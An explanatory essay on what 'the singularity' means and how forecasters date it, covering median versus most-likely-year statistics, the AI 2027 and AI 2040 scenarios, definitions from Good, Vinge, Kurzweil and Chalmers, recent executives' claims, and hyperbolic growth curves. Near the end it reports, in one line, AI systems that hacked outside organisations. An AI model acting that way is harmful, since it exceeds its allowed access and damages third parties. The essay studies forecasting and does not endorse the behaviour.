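# Defining and dating the technological singularity: is it fifteen years away?

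## What it means to say the singularity is fifteen years away

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, in most versions by machines that come to out-think people. Writers disagree about what the break would consist of, so they also disagree about how anyone would know it had happened. Some people who write about the future still assume a "pre-singularity" period of about fifteen years. To test that assumption, a reader would need to know when the fifteen years start, what event ends them, and how sure the writer is.

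The claim that the singularity is fifteen years away specifies a date only if the reader knows when the fifteen years begin. Fifteen years from 2025 is 2040, and fifteen years from December 2026 is late 2041. A year's difference hardly matters in a forecast this loose, but a writer who repeats "fifteen years" every year moves the predicted date a year later each time.

A forecast that names a calendar year doesn't have this problem. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in 2021 one of the group's members, Eli Lifland, roughly shared the view that transformative AI (AI with an effect at least comparable to the industrial revolution's) had a better than 10% chance of arriving "within 15 years (by 2036)". Because the forecast names 2036, nobody can quietly restart the fifteen years,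 and at most ten of them remain. The same forecast gave about 2060 as the date by which the chance would reach 50%, so quoting "fifteen years" without the 10% would badly misrepresent it.

### The milestones that forecasters date

Forecasters seldom put a date on "the singularity" itself. They date milestones that are easier to recognise, which run in roughly this order of difficulty:

1. Automated coding. The AI Futures Project's version is the Automated Coder, AI that a leading AI company would rather keep for coding than keep its human software engineers.
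2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work. Each forecaster sets an exact threshold. The AI Futures Project sets a high one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
3. Superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.
4. Automation of all mental work. Here the "virtually" goes and cost comes in: machines can do every desk job, down to the last awkward one, for less than a person would charge.
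5. Automation of all physical work, which takes robots as well as software.
6. Adoption across the economy. Firms, hospitals and governments actually use the machines.

The order is only rough. Cheap, competent machines could take over all mental work without being much smarter than the best humans, and many firms will adopt the easy parts of the list long before anyone finishes the hard ones.

A writer may equate the singularity with one of these milestones or place it beyond them, since none of them is the singularity by definition. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses "transformative AI" for machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It calls their arrival the threshold moment for the singularity, by which it means a state in which the economy and civilisation no longer need human input. The arrival of transformative AI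 and the singularity itself could therefore have different dates.

The choice of milestone matters more the further apart the milestones lie. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In that scenario, as Scott Alexander summarized it in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, and machines run most of the economy by about 2029. If events went like that, the choice of milestone would make little difference. But someone who expects robots and regulators to take decades could accept superintelligence in the early 2030s and still deny that any singularity will come by 2041, if the word means a transformed economy.

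In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement over dates to mismatches of this kind. One forecaster may date a technical capability, another its deployment and a third the transformation of society. They don't think these mismatches explain all of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

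The wording needs close reading even when a source supplies a definition. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) polled 2,778 AI researchers. One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Another concerned full automation of labour, the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues describe this second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. The error is small, but it turns a forecast about building machines into one about using them.

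### Median, most likely year and probability by a date

Suppose the event is settled. A forecaster still won't have a date for it, only a set of probabilities spread over many years. Here is an invented example, for some milestone as seen from the end of 2026:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
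| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 7% | 26% |
| 2031 | 6% | 32% |
| 2032 | 5% | 37% |
| 2033 | 4% | 41% |
| 2034–2036 | 9% (3% a year) | 50% |
| 2037–2041 | 10% (2% a year) | 60% |
| After 2041 | 25% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2029, with a 9% chance. The forecaster gives an 81% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. The median is the end of 2036, by which point the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median is seven years later than the mode because the event can't happen before now but could be late by any amount, so the probabilities are concentrated in the early years and trail off over decades.

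The third kind of statement is the probability that the singularity will happen by a given date, in this case 60% by the end of 2041. It suits a fixed window best because it shows how much of the forecast's probability falls within that window.

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, explains that the average waiting time is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that the event never comes. One can average over only the futures in which the event does come, but that average leaves out the chance that it never does. The same restriction changes the median. Excluding the 15% "never" from the table moves it from the end of 2036 to the middle of 2034.

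So the same forecaster could honestly give the year as 2029, 2034 or 2036, or say "probably by 2041". A claim that the singularity is "fifteen years away" might mean that the median falls in late 2041, or that the event will probably have come by then. A pre-singularity period of fifteen years, read literally, implies that the event will not come sooner. On the invented numbers, the chance that it arrives in 2041 is 2%, so nobody with a spread of this shape should expect the period to last almost exactly fifteen years.

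Better information would narrow some of the spread, but perhaps not all of it. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an equation in which AI capability, A, raises its own rate of growth: dA/dt = cA^(1+ε). When ε is above zero, A reaches infinity at a finite time, which the equation fixes exactly. The paper then replaces this smooth growth with separate improvements, each of which multiplies A by some factor. They arrive at random times, but faster on average as A rises. When ε is above zero, A is still certain to reach infinity at a finite time, but that time is now random.

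If ε is 0.39, the illustrative value Li and colleagues use, and each improvement doubles capability, with the first arriving after 4.5 months on average, the smooth equation puts the explosion at 16.65 months. The formulas for the random version give an average wait of about 19 months, with a standard deviation of about 7. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, so when the expected wait is down to two months, the standard deviation is still more than a third of it. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of real AI. The example still shows that even someone who was certain of a singularity, and who knew every constant in the law behind it, could not name its date.

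The best-known confusion over an AI date came from mistaking the mode, or most likely year, for the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2027 for AGI when the group began drafting in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because, Scott Alexander admitted, "it would be annoying to change". Alexander's launch post acknowledged the later date in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

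In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the doomsday date had moved. The group's correction lists the errors in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output is a third statistic, and it can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

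Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027 instead makes the delay look like three and a half years, but the extra year comes entirely from the choice of starting date.

The newspapers were wrong, but the authors had made the mistake easy. They concede that they had not displayed the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently, and a scenario named after a year was bound to be read as a prediction of that year. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, that their medians were "somewhat longer", and that they don't know exactly when AGI will come.

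Economists have made the same mistake. Growiec and Prettner list 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047 as "expected arrival dates" of transformative AI from different sources, but these dates don't all estimate the same quantity. One of their two sources for 2027 is *AI 2027*, so that date is a most likely year, while 2032 and 2047 are medians. The 2047 date is the AI Impacts figure for HLMI, which is defined differently from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AGI.

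### Forecasts that hold only on a condition

A forecast may also be conditional. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". A large war or a bad enough pandemic could violate that assumption, so an even chance of HLMI by some year under the assumption is not quite an even chance overall.

The invented forecaster's overall probability can be calculated from conditional ones. Suppose the chance of the event by the end of 2041 is 75% if nothing slows development and 15% if governments slow it deliberately, and there is a one in four chance that governments do so. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 75% plus 0.25 × 15%, or 60%, as in the table. Someone who quotes the 75% and someone who quotes the 60% may hold identical beliefs. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to publish more of the conditional numbers, because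 an official can't tell from a bare "20% chance" whether a given policy would change it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the closest published match to a pre-singularity period of about fifteen years, but its date is also conditional. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow the development of superintelligence, which arrives in 2040, about fourteen years after publication. Without their decisive action, it would have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the premise as being that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

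Why that length and not five years, or fifty? Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, as a personal account that the project has not endorsed. The plan holds AI at about the level of top human geniuses for roughly ten years, so that these systems can work out how to make superintelligence safe. That pushes the date back. Several things limit how far it can go:

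- Treaties decay. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START arms treaties managed a few decades.
- Inspectors would miss some chips, by the group's estimate 1.5% of them, and a secret project running on those chips could set off its own intelligence explosion (a loop in which AI improves AI, each advance speeding the next) after somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, until dangerous AI needs so little hardware that no inspector could find it.
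- The other dangers that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, add up during the wait.

Alexander concludes that the signatories should get what they want from the agreement within "a decade or two". The year 2040 is an even looser estimate. By then, in the scenario, governments trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so further delay would do much less harm. Alexander writes that the intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100, they should be allowed to. The fourteen years therefore depend mainly on guesses about how long a treaty would hold and how many chips inspectors would find, and hardly at all on how long superintelligence takes to build.

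## How writers have defined the singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a break in human history involves no date and no thinking machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, recalls a conversation about the ever faster changes in technology and in the way people live. The acceleration, Ulam writes, seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. (The idea that technology accelerates was already old. In 1904, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled.)

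Ulam's sentence gives no way to check whether the singularity has come. Technology appeared to be approaching one in the 1950s, and it may well still appear to be in 2041.

### Machines that out-think people

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the singularity, which he called an "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

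Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one activity, the design of machines. An AI that outdid every chip designer and AI researcher could start the explosion even if it were bad at writing novels. The explosion could therefore begin before any machine met Good's definition, and someone watching for such a machine would notice late.

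Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first applied the word "singularity" to machines of this kind on a panel in 1982, and then in a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the key passage, in which Vinge wrote that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The passage describes an event (something smarter than people exists) and a consequence (people can't foresee what follows). Vinge gave no date beyond "soon", but he added that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

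In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge explained how this differed from von Neumann's idea. Both expected an unknowable future. Vinge's fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans, while von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Ten years after the Omni piece came the fuller version, written for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

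- computers that "wake up"
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so close that the person using one counts as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human brain

In his essay, Vinge predicted that the means of creating superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Readers might not know when the thirty years began, a problem he called "a relative-time ambiguity", so he also gave calendar years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

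Vinge also described what people would see as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, ideas took decades to sink in; by 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, although he acknowledged that he might just be getting less imaginative. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and the "Post-Human era" would follow within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. If the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvement.

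Two of Vernor Vinge's remarks rule out signs of the singularity that a modern reader might accept. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so high test scores can't be a sign. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from the strong kind, which differs from a human mind in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without producing any human insight. An AI that does a year of competent office work in an afternoon would therefore be superhuman only in the weak sense.

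### Kurzweil's dates and Yudkowsky's three schools

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity and its best-known date, 2045, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He ties the 2045 date to a projection that the machine intelligence created in that year alone will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

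Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, sixteen years later. The fifteen-year window ends in late 2041, so it includes only the first of these. Good or Vinge would have found the gap strange, since on their accounts machines that surpass people should set off runaway improvement almost at once.

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained why such views clash. He sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

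| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
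| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process |

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Yudkowsky describes a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the explosion claim, because chips should improve faster once minds that run at the speed of transistors are designing them.

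Kurzweil gets his 2045 date by extending smooth curves sixteen years past his 2029 date for human-level AI, the point after which, according to the other two schools, the curves can no longer predict progress. The 2029 date doesn't have this problem, so someone can consistently accept his method for human-level AI and reject it for everything after.

Three schools are too few to cover everything people have meant. The taxonomy in Anders Sandberg's *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists nine meanings. Three of them match Yudkowsky's schools, and these are the rest:

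- Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools, with or without AI.
- Emergence of superintelligence: minds smarter than human ones appear, by whatever route and at whatever speed.
- Phase transition: society or life itself moves to a new form of organisation, for example when machines succeed people.
- Complexity disaster: an ever more interconnected world becomes unstable and passes through a crisis, after which it has to work differently.
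- Inflexion point: technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment of fastest change, just before the slowdown.
- Infinite progress: some measure of progress reaches infinity in a finite time.

If the singularity is defined as an inflexion point, a singularity in 2041 would mean that technological progress starts to slow that year, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term. Yudkowsky objected that this version is only a definition, with no argument for why the moment would matter.

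*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) prefers to define the singularity as infinite progress, rather than use the "weak" definition that machines merely exceed human intelligence, because people can argue forever about which level of intelligence counts, while a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level. But infinite progress is physically impossible, as Growiec and Prettner point out for economic output, so a forecaster who took this definition literally would have to say the singularity will never happen.

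AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, describes the word "singularity" as inconsistently used and no longer common among people who work on AI alignment.

### Chalmers's argument and its escape clauses

The philosopher David Chalmers did the most to turn the idea into an argument that people could attack step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense of the word (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The paper uses the core sense, and defines three levels of machine:

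- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". Together they imply that AI++ will come before too long.

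Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers should eventually be able to copy it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people trying to produce it should be able to do so faster.

The second premise depends on how engineers build AI. They can nearly always improve a program they have written or trained. But if they built AI by copying a brain, a more accurate copy would only give them the same brain. Chalmers expects that copied brains would still help people find a method they could extend.

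The third premise is Good's loop. It rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never passes about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds proportionality plausible because small differences between human designers already lead to huge differences in what they design.

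The argument depends on some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and on other abilities rising with it. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. If the other abilities don't rise too, machines' programming ability could grow explosively while they stay mediocre at science or at making peace.

Chalmers calls anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems a defeater, such as disasters, a lack of desire to go ahead, or active prevention. He doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, since his conclusion would then be nearly empty. The agreement between governments in *AI 2040* is a defeater in this sense, at least while it lasts.

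Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Vinge had argued that they couldn't work, because a country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they gave the same reason for believing that the American government wouldn't block such research.

Chalmers keeps the dates deliberately loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In his own estimates in 2010, he said he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040 and put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Human-level AI is the lowest of his three levels. The highest, AI++, is more demanding than superintelligence as most current forecasters define it, since an AI could be much better than the best humans at virtually everything without surpassing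 them by as much as they surpass mice. A forecast of superintelligence by 2041 therefore doesn't imply AI++ by that date.

### A state of the economy, or a stretch of fast change

Economists look for the singularity in the economy rather than in the laboratory. Growiec and Prettner define it as the point at which the economy no longer needs human input. Today people and machines are complements, because a machine makes its operator more productive but output can't grow far without people. Once machines can do all the essential tasks, people compete with them and keep only the jobs they will do for less money than machines would cost. Growth then comes from adding more chips and robots. Growiec and Prettner expect that growth could rise towards the historical pace of Moore's law, which they put at 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the usual growth of the world economy.

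A statistical office could look for signs like these. The definition also differs from Good's and Vinge's. Machines only slightly better than people at each job could bring about this singularity, even with no mind far above the human level. But a vast intelligence confined to data centres wouldn't count while people still had to build the power stations.

Most of these writers describe the singularity as a threshold. Walsh (2016), who argues against the idea in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, explicitly defines it as the point in time at which people build a machine that can redesign itself, and its intelligence then begins to grow exponentially. Others describe a period. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in every careful account of a singularity by mid-century, but the discontinuity may last a few hours or be spread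 over decades.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come within extremely short times and together change the human condition within a person's lifetime. By the end of the period, many material problems would take only days or weeks to solve. Erden gives no date, and thought that the AI of the time couldn't drive such a process, mainly because it couldn't keep learning without losing what it already knew.

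If the singularity is defined as a period, "fifteen years away" could refer to its start or its end. The start is also hard to recognise at the time, because whether it is the start depends on what happens later.

### The claims that it has already begun

Since 2025 several heads of AI companies have said that the singularity has arrived or nearly arrived. Elon Musk wrote in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", though he described it as part of one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. Musk also suggested that summer that it had arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that his evidence included AI systems that had hacked outside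 organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". The founders of the payments company Stripe dated the singularity to January 1, 2026.

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can get back out. The singularity lies further in, and someone who fell through the boundary of a large black hole might notice nothing special. Taken strictly, then, Altman's 2025 statement that we are past the event horizon means that nobody can turn back now. No benchmark score could confirm that, but a successful treaty to halt development would refute it. As long as governments could still sign such a treaty, the horizon was still ahead.

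The 2026 statement is easier to test, and by Good's definition it is false. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, calls it "laughable" in Live Science's report, because a singularity is supposed to go beyond AI that matches experts at everything. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AI should do as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it AGI. They include writing Oscar-quality screenplays, writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Good's machine would have to far surpass the best human experts at these tasks and in every other field.

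Musk's evidence from mathematics is stronger than his evidence from the hacks. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the hacks showed badly isolated test systems and a lot of tedious, unoriginal attack code. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the mathematics. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that in September 2026 as many as 10,000 of OpenAI's agents, working together, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. That is superhuman performance in one of the hardest intellectual activities, but Good's definition covers all intellectual activities.

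By Chalmers's core sense, the claim depends on whether AI is now improving AI in a loop that feeds itself. Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, sorts the existing examples:

- AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, inside a learning framework that people had designed and that stayed fixed.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at further rewriting.
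- AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model underneath it.

These systems improve parts of their own machinery, but Klainerman finds nothing close to a general intelligence that accelerates itself using only computing power, energy and data. That is a stricter standard than Chalmers's. A self-improvement loop could speed up for years while still needing people, so their involvement doesn't prove that no explosion has started. Crowcroft grants that AI improvement achieved mainly through AI is "certainly a thing slowly arriving", though he compares it to programmers writing better programming tools.

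The singularity has not happened by Vinge's standard, though its symptoms are present. Automation is reaching higher-level jobs, as he predicted. But he expected a post-human era within a month or two of its arrival. People still run the companies, including Altman's, well over a year after Altman declared that the takeoff had started. The singularity has most clearly not happened by Growiec and Prettner's test, because the world economy would collapse if people stopped working. They wrote in April 2026 that the transformative economic effects were yet to come.

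The claim is true under the looser definitions. Technology certainly appears to be approaching something, as it did to von Neumann, but a singularity in that sense didn't begin in 2026. Erden's definition of the singularity as a period fits Altman's claim better, because it requires no tipping point and breakthroughs in mathematics have come very close together. But it also requires a changed human condition, which is a prediction nobody can check yet. Hassabis's foothills metaphor fits almost any definition, because it commits him only to a singularity at some point in the future.

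Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. People in 1990 or 2010 could have had the same impression, so it is not evidence that 2026 is special. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

By Altman's usage, the pre-singularity period has already ended. By Kurzweil's, it has about nineteen years to go.

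| Definition | Observable sign | Author's date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, reported by Ulam: a break beyond which human affairs can't continue as before | None given | None |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine sets off an intelligence explosion | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity, which then designs better machines | More likely than not before 2001 |
| Vinge in 1983: intelligences greater than human make the future impenetrable | Realistic extrapolation fails | "Soon" |
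| Vinge in 1993: technology creates superhuman intelligence | A mind beyond the human level, by any of four routes, then a runaway within weeks or months | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil: a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life for good | Machine intelligence created in one year is a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | 2045 (human-level AI by 2029) |
| Chalmers: an intelligence explosion that leads to AI++ | Machines as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse | Within centuries; human-level AI probably by 2100 |
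| Growiec and Prettner: the economy and civilisation need no human input | Production and research continue without people; output might grow 20–30% a year | None of their own |
| Erden: a period of greatly accelerated breakthroughs | Major material problems fall in days or weeks, and the human condition changes within a lifetime | None |
| Altman in 2026: a continuous exponential with no tipping point | None given | Already under way |

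## Singularities read off growth curves

Some forecasters date the singularity by plotting population, economic output or the pace of major events over centuries or longer, fitting a curve to the data, and extending the curve until it becomes infinite. The method needs no theory of AI, but it gives a date only if the curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

Exponential growth does not produce a singularity, because the growing quantity is finite at every date. A quantity that grows by 3% a year, for example, doubles about every 23 years, and infinitely many doublings of equal length would take infinitely long.

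For the curve to reach infinity, the growth rate itself has to rise as the quantity grows. In the simplest version, a quantity Y (world output, say) follows the equation that Li and colleagues used for AI capability:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and growth is hyperbolic. With b at 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large has twice the growth rate.

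To find when Y becomes infinite, divide the equation by Y^(1+b) and integrate from today's level, Y₀:

Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/(abY₀^b), when Y must be infinite. Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate, g, the time left is 1/(bg).

If g is 3% and b is 0.5, the time left is about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 67 years. A curve that starts at 3% growth needs a b of about 2.2 to become infinite within fifteen years. Each doubling of the economy would then multiply its growth rate by more than 4.5.

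### Two kinds of growth explosion

Growth can speed up without limit while output stays finite at every date. This happens if the growth rate is 3% today and doubles every ten years, passing 30% after 33 years. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does on the hyperbolic curve. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes a similar distinction for intelligence, using "singularity" only for the infinite kind and "explosion" for a merely rapid rise.

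The type of singularity depends on what the machines do. Suppose they can do all the work of production, so that output is proportional to the stock of machines. If technology doesn't change, the economy grows at a constant, though perhaps high, rate. If technology improves at a steady pace, the growth rate keeps rising, which is Type I. Type II usually needs another feedback loop, in which the extra output makes technology improve faster.

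*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models economic growth with and without automated innovation. If technology advances at a pace set outside the model, and machines can do every task within five or twenty years, growth rises to about ten times its usual rate but stays finite. If machines also automate innovation, enough automation can produce what the paper calls a "growth singularity". In another version, a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals stops growth.

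A growth curve fixes a date only for a Type II explosion. The date of a Type I explosion depends on the threshold someone chooses, such as 30% growth.

### The population curve that became infinite in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. On the fitted curve, each doubling takes almost exactly half as long as the last, and the population becomes infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They published the result in Science as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", choosing the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

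They also calculated how accurately earlier people could have predicted doomsday with the same equation. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast seemed to be improving over time.

The population kept up with the predicted curve for decades. Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University reported in Science in 1987 that it was "Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The population was so far ahead that the curve didn't overtake it until about 2000, so population totals alone would have revealed the break about thirty years late.

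By 13 November 2025 the curve required 179 billion people. There were about 8 billion.

The margin of five and a half years measured how closely the old data fixed the date, assuming that population would stay on the curve, but didn't include the chance that people would start having fewer children. The date was also less certain than it looked. The post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

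### Curves through the whole of history

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same kind of curve to two lists of turning points. Theodore Modis compiled one, which Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*. It runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and includes the first mammals, agriculture and the printing press. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled the other, which starts with the origin of life. They worked independently and from entirely different sources.

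Korotayev took the rate of change at each event to be one divided by the number of years until the next. For Modis's list, the best fit is a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. That gives about one turning point per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. Panov's list gives a nearly identical curve that becomes infinite in 2027. (Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev points out that an exponential curve has no singular date.)

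Korotayev reads 2027 and 2029 as marking a singularity only in the sense of an inflexion point, after which change slows down, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. He doesn't expect an explosion in either year because world population followed a curve of the same form and left it in the early 1970s, decades before the date at which that curve becomes infinite.

The agreement between the two lists is less impressive than it seems. Each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation, but the events range from billions of years ago to a few years ago. Moving the singular date by a decade barely changes the fit to events before the Renaissance, so the date depends on the last few events, which a compiler is also most likely to divide too finely. Anyone who splits the past into ever shorter periods towards the present will get a curve that becomes infinite near their own lifetime. Hutter,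 citing the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, warns about this kind of data selection in Kurzweil's plots.

The earlier dates that Korotayev lists strengthen the suspicion. Henry Adams got 1921 from one calculation in 1909 and 2025 from another. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko dated the singularity to 1981. Panov used a different method from Korotayev's on the same list and got 2004, where Korotayev got 2027.

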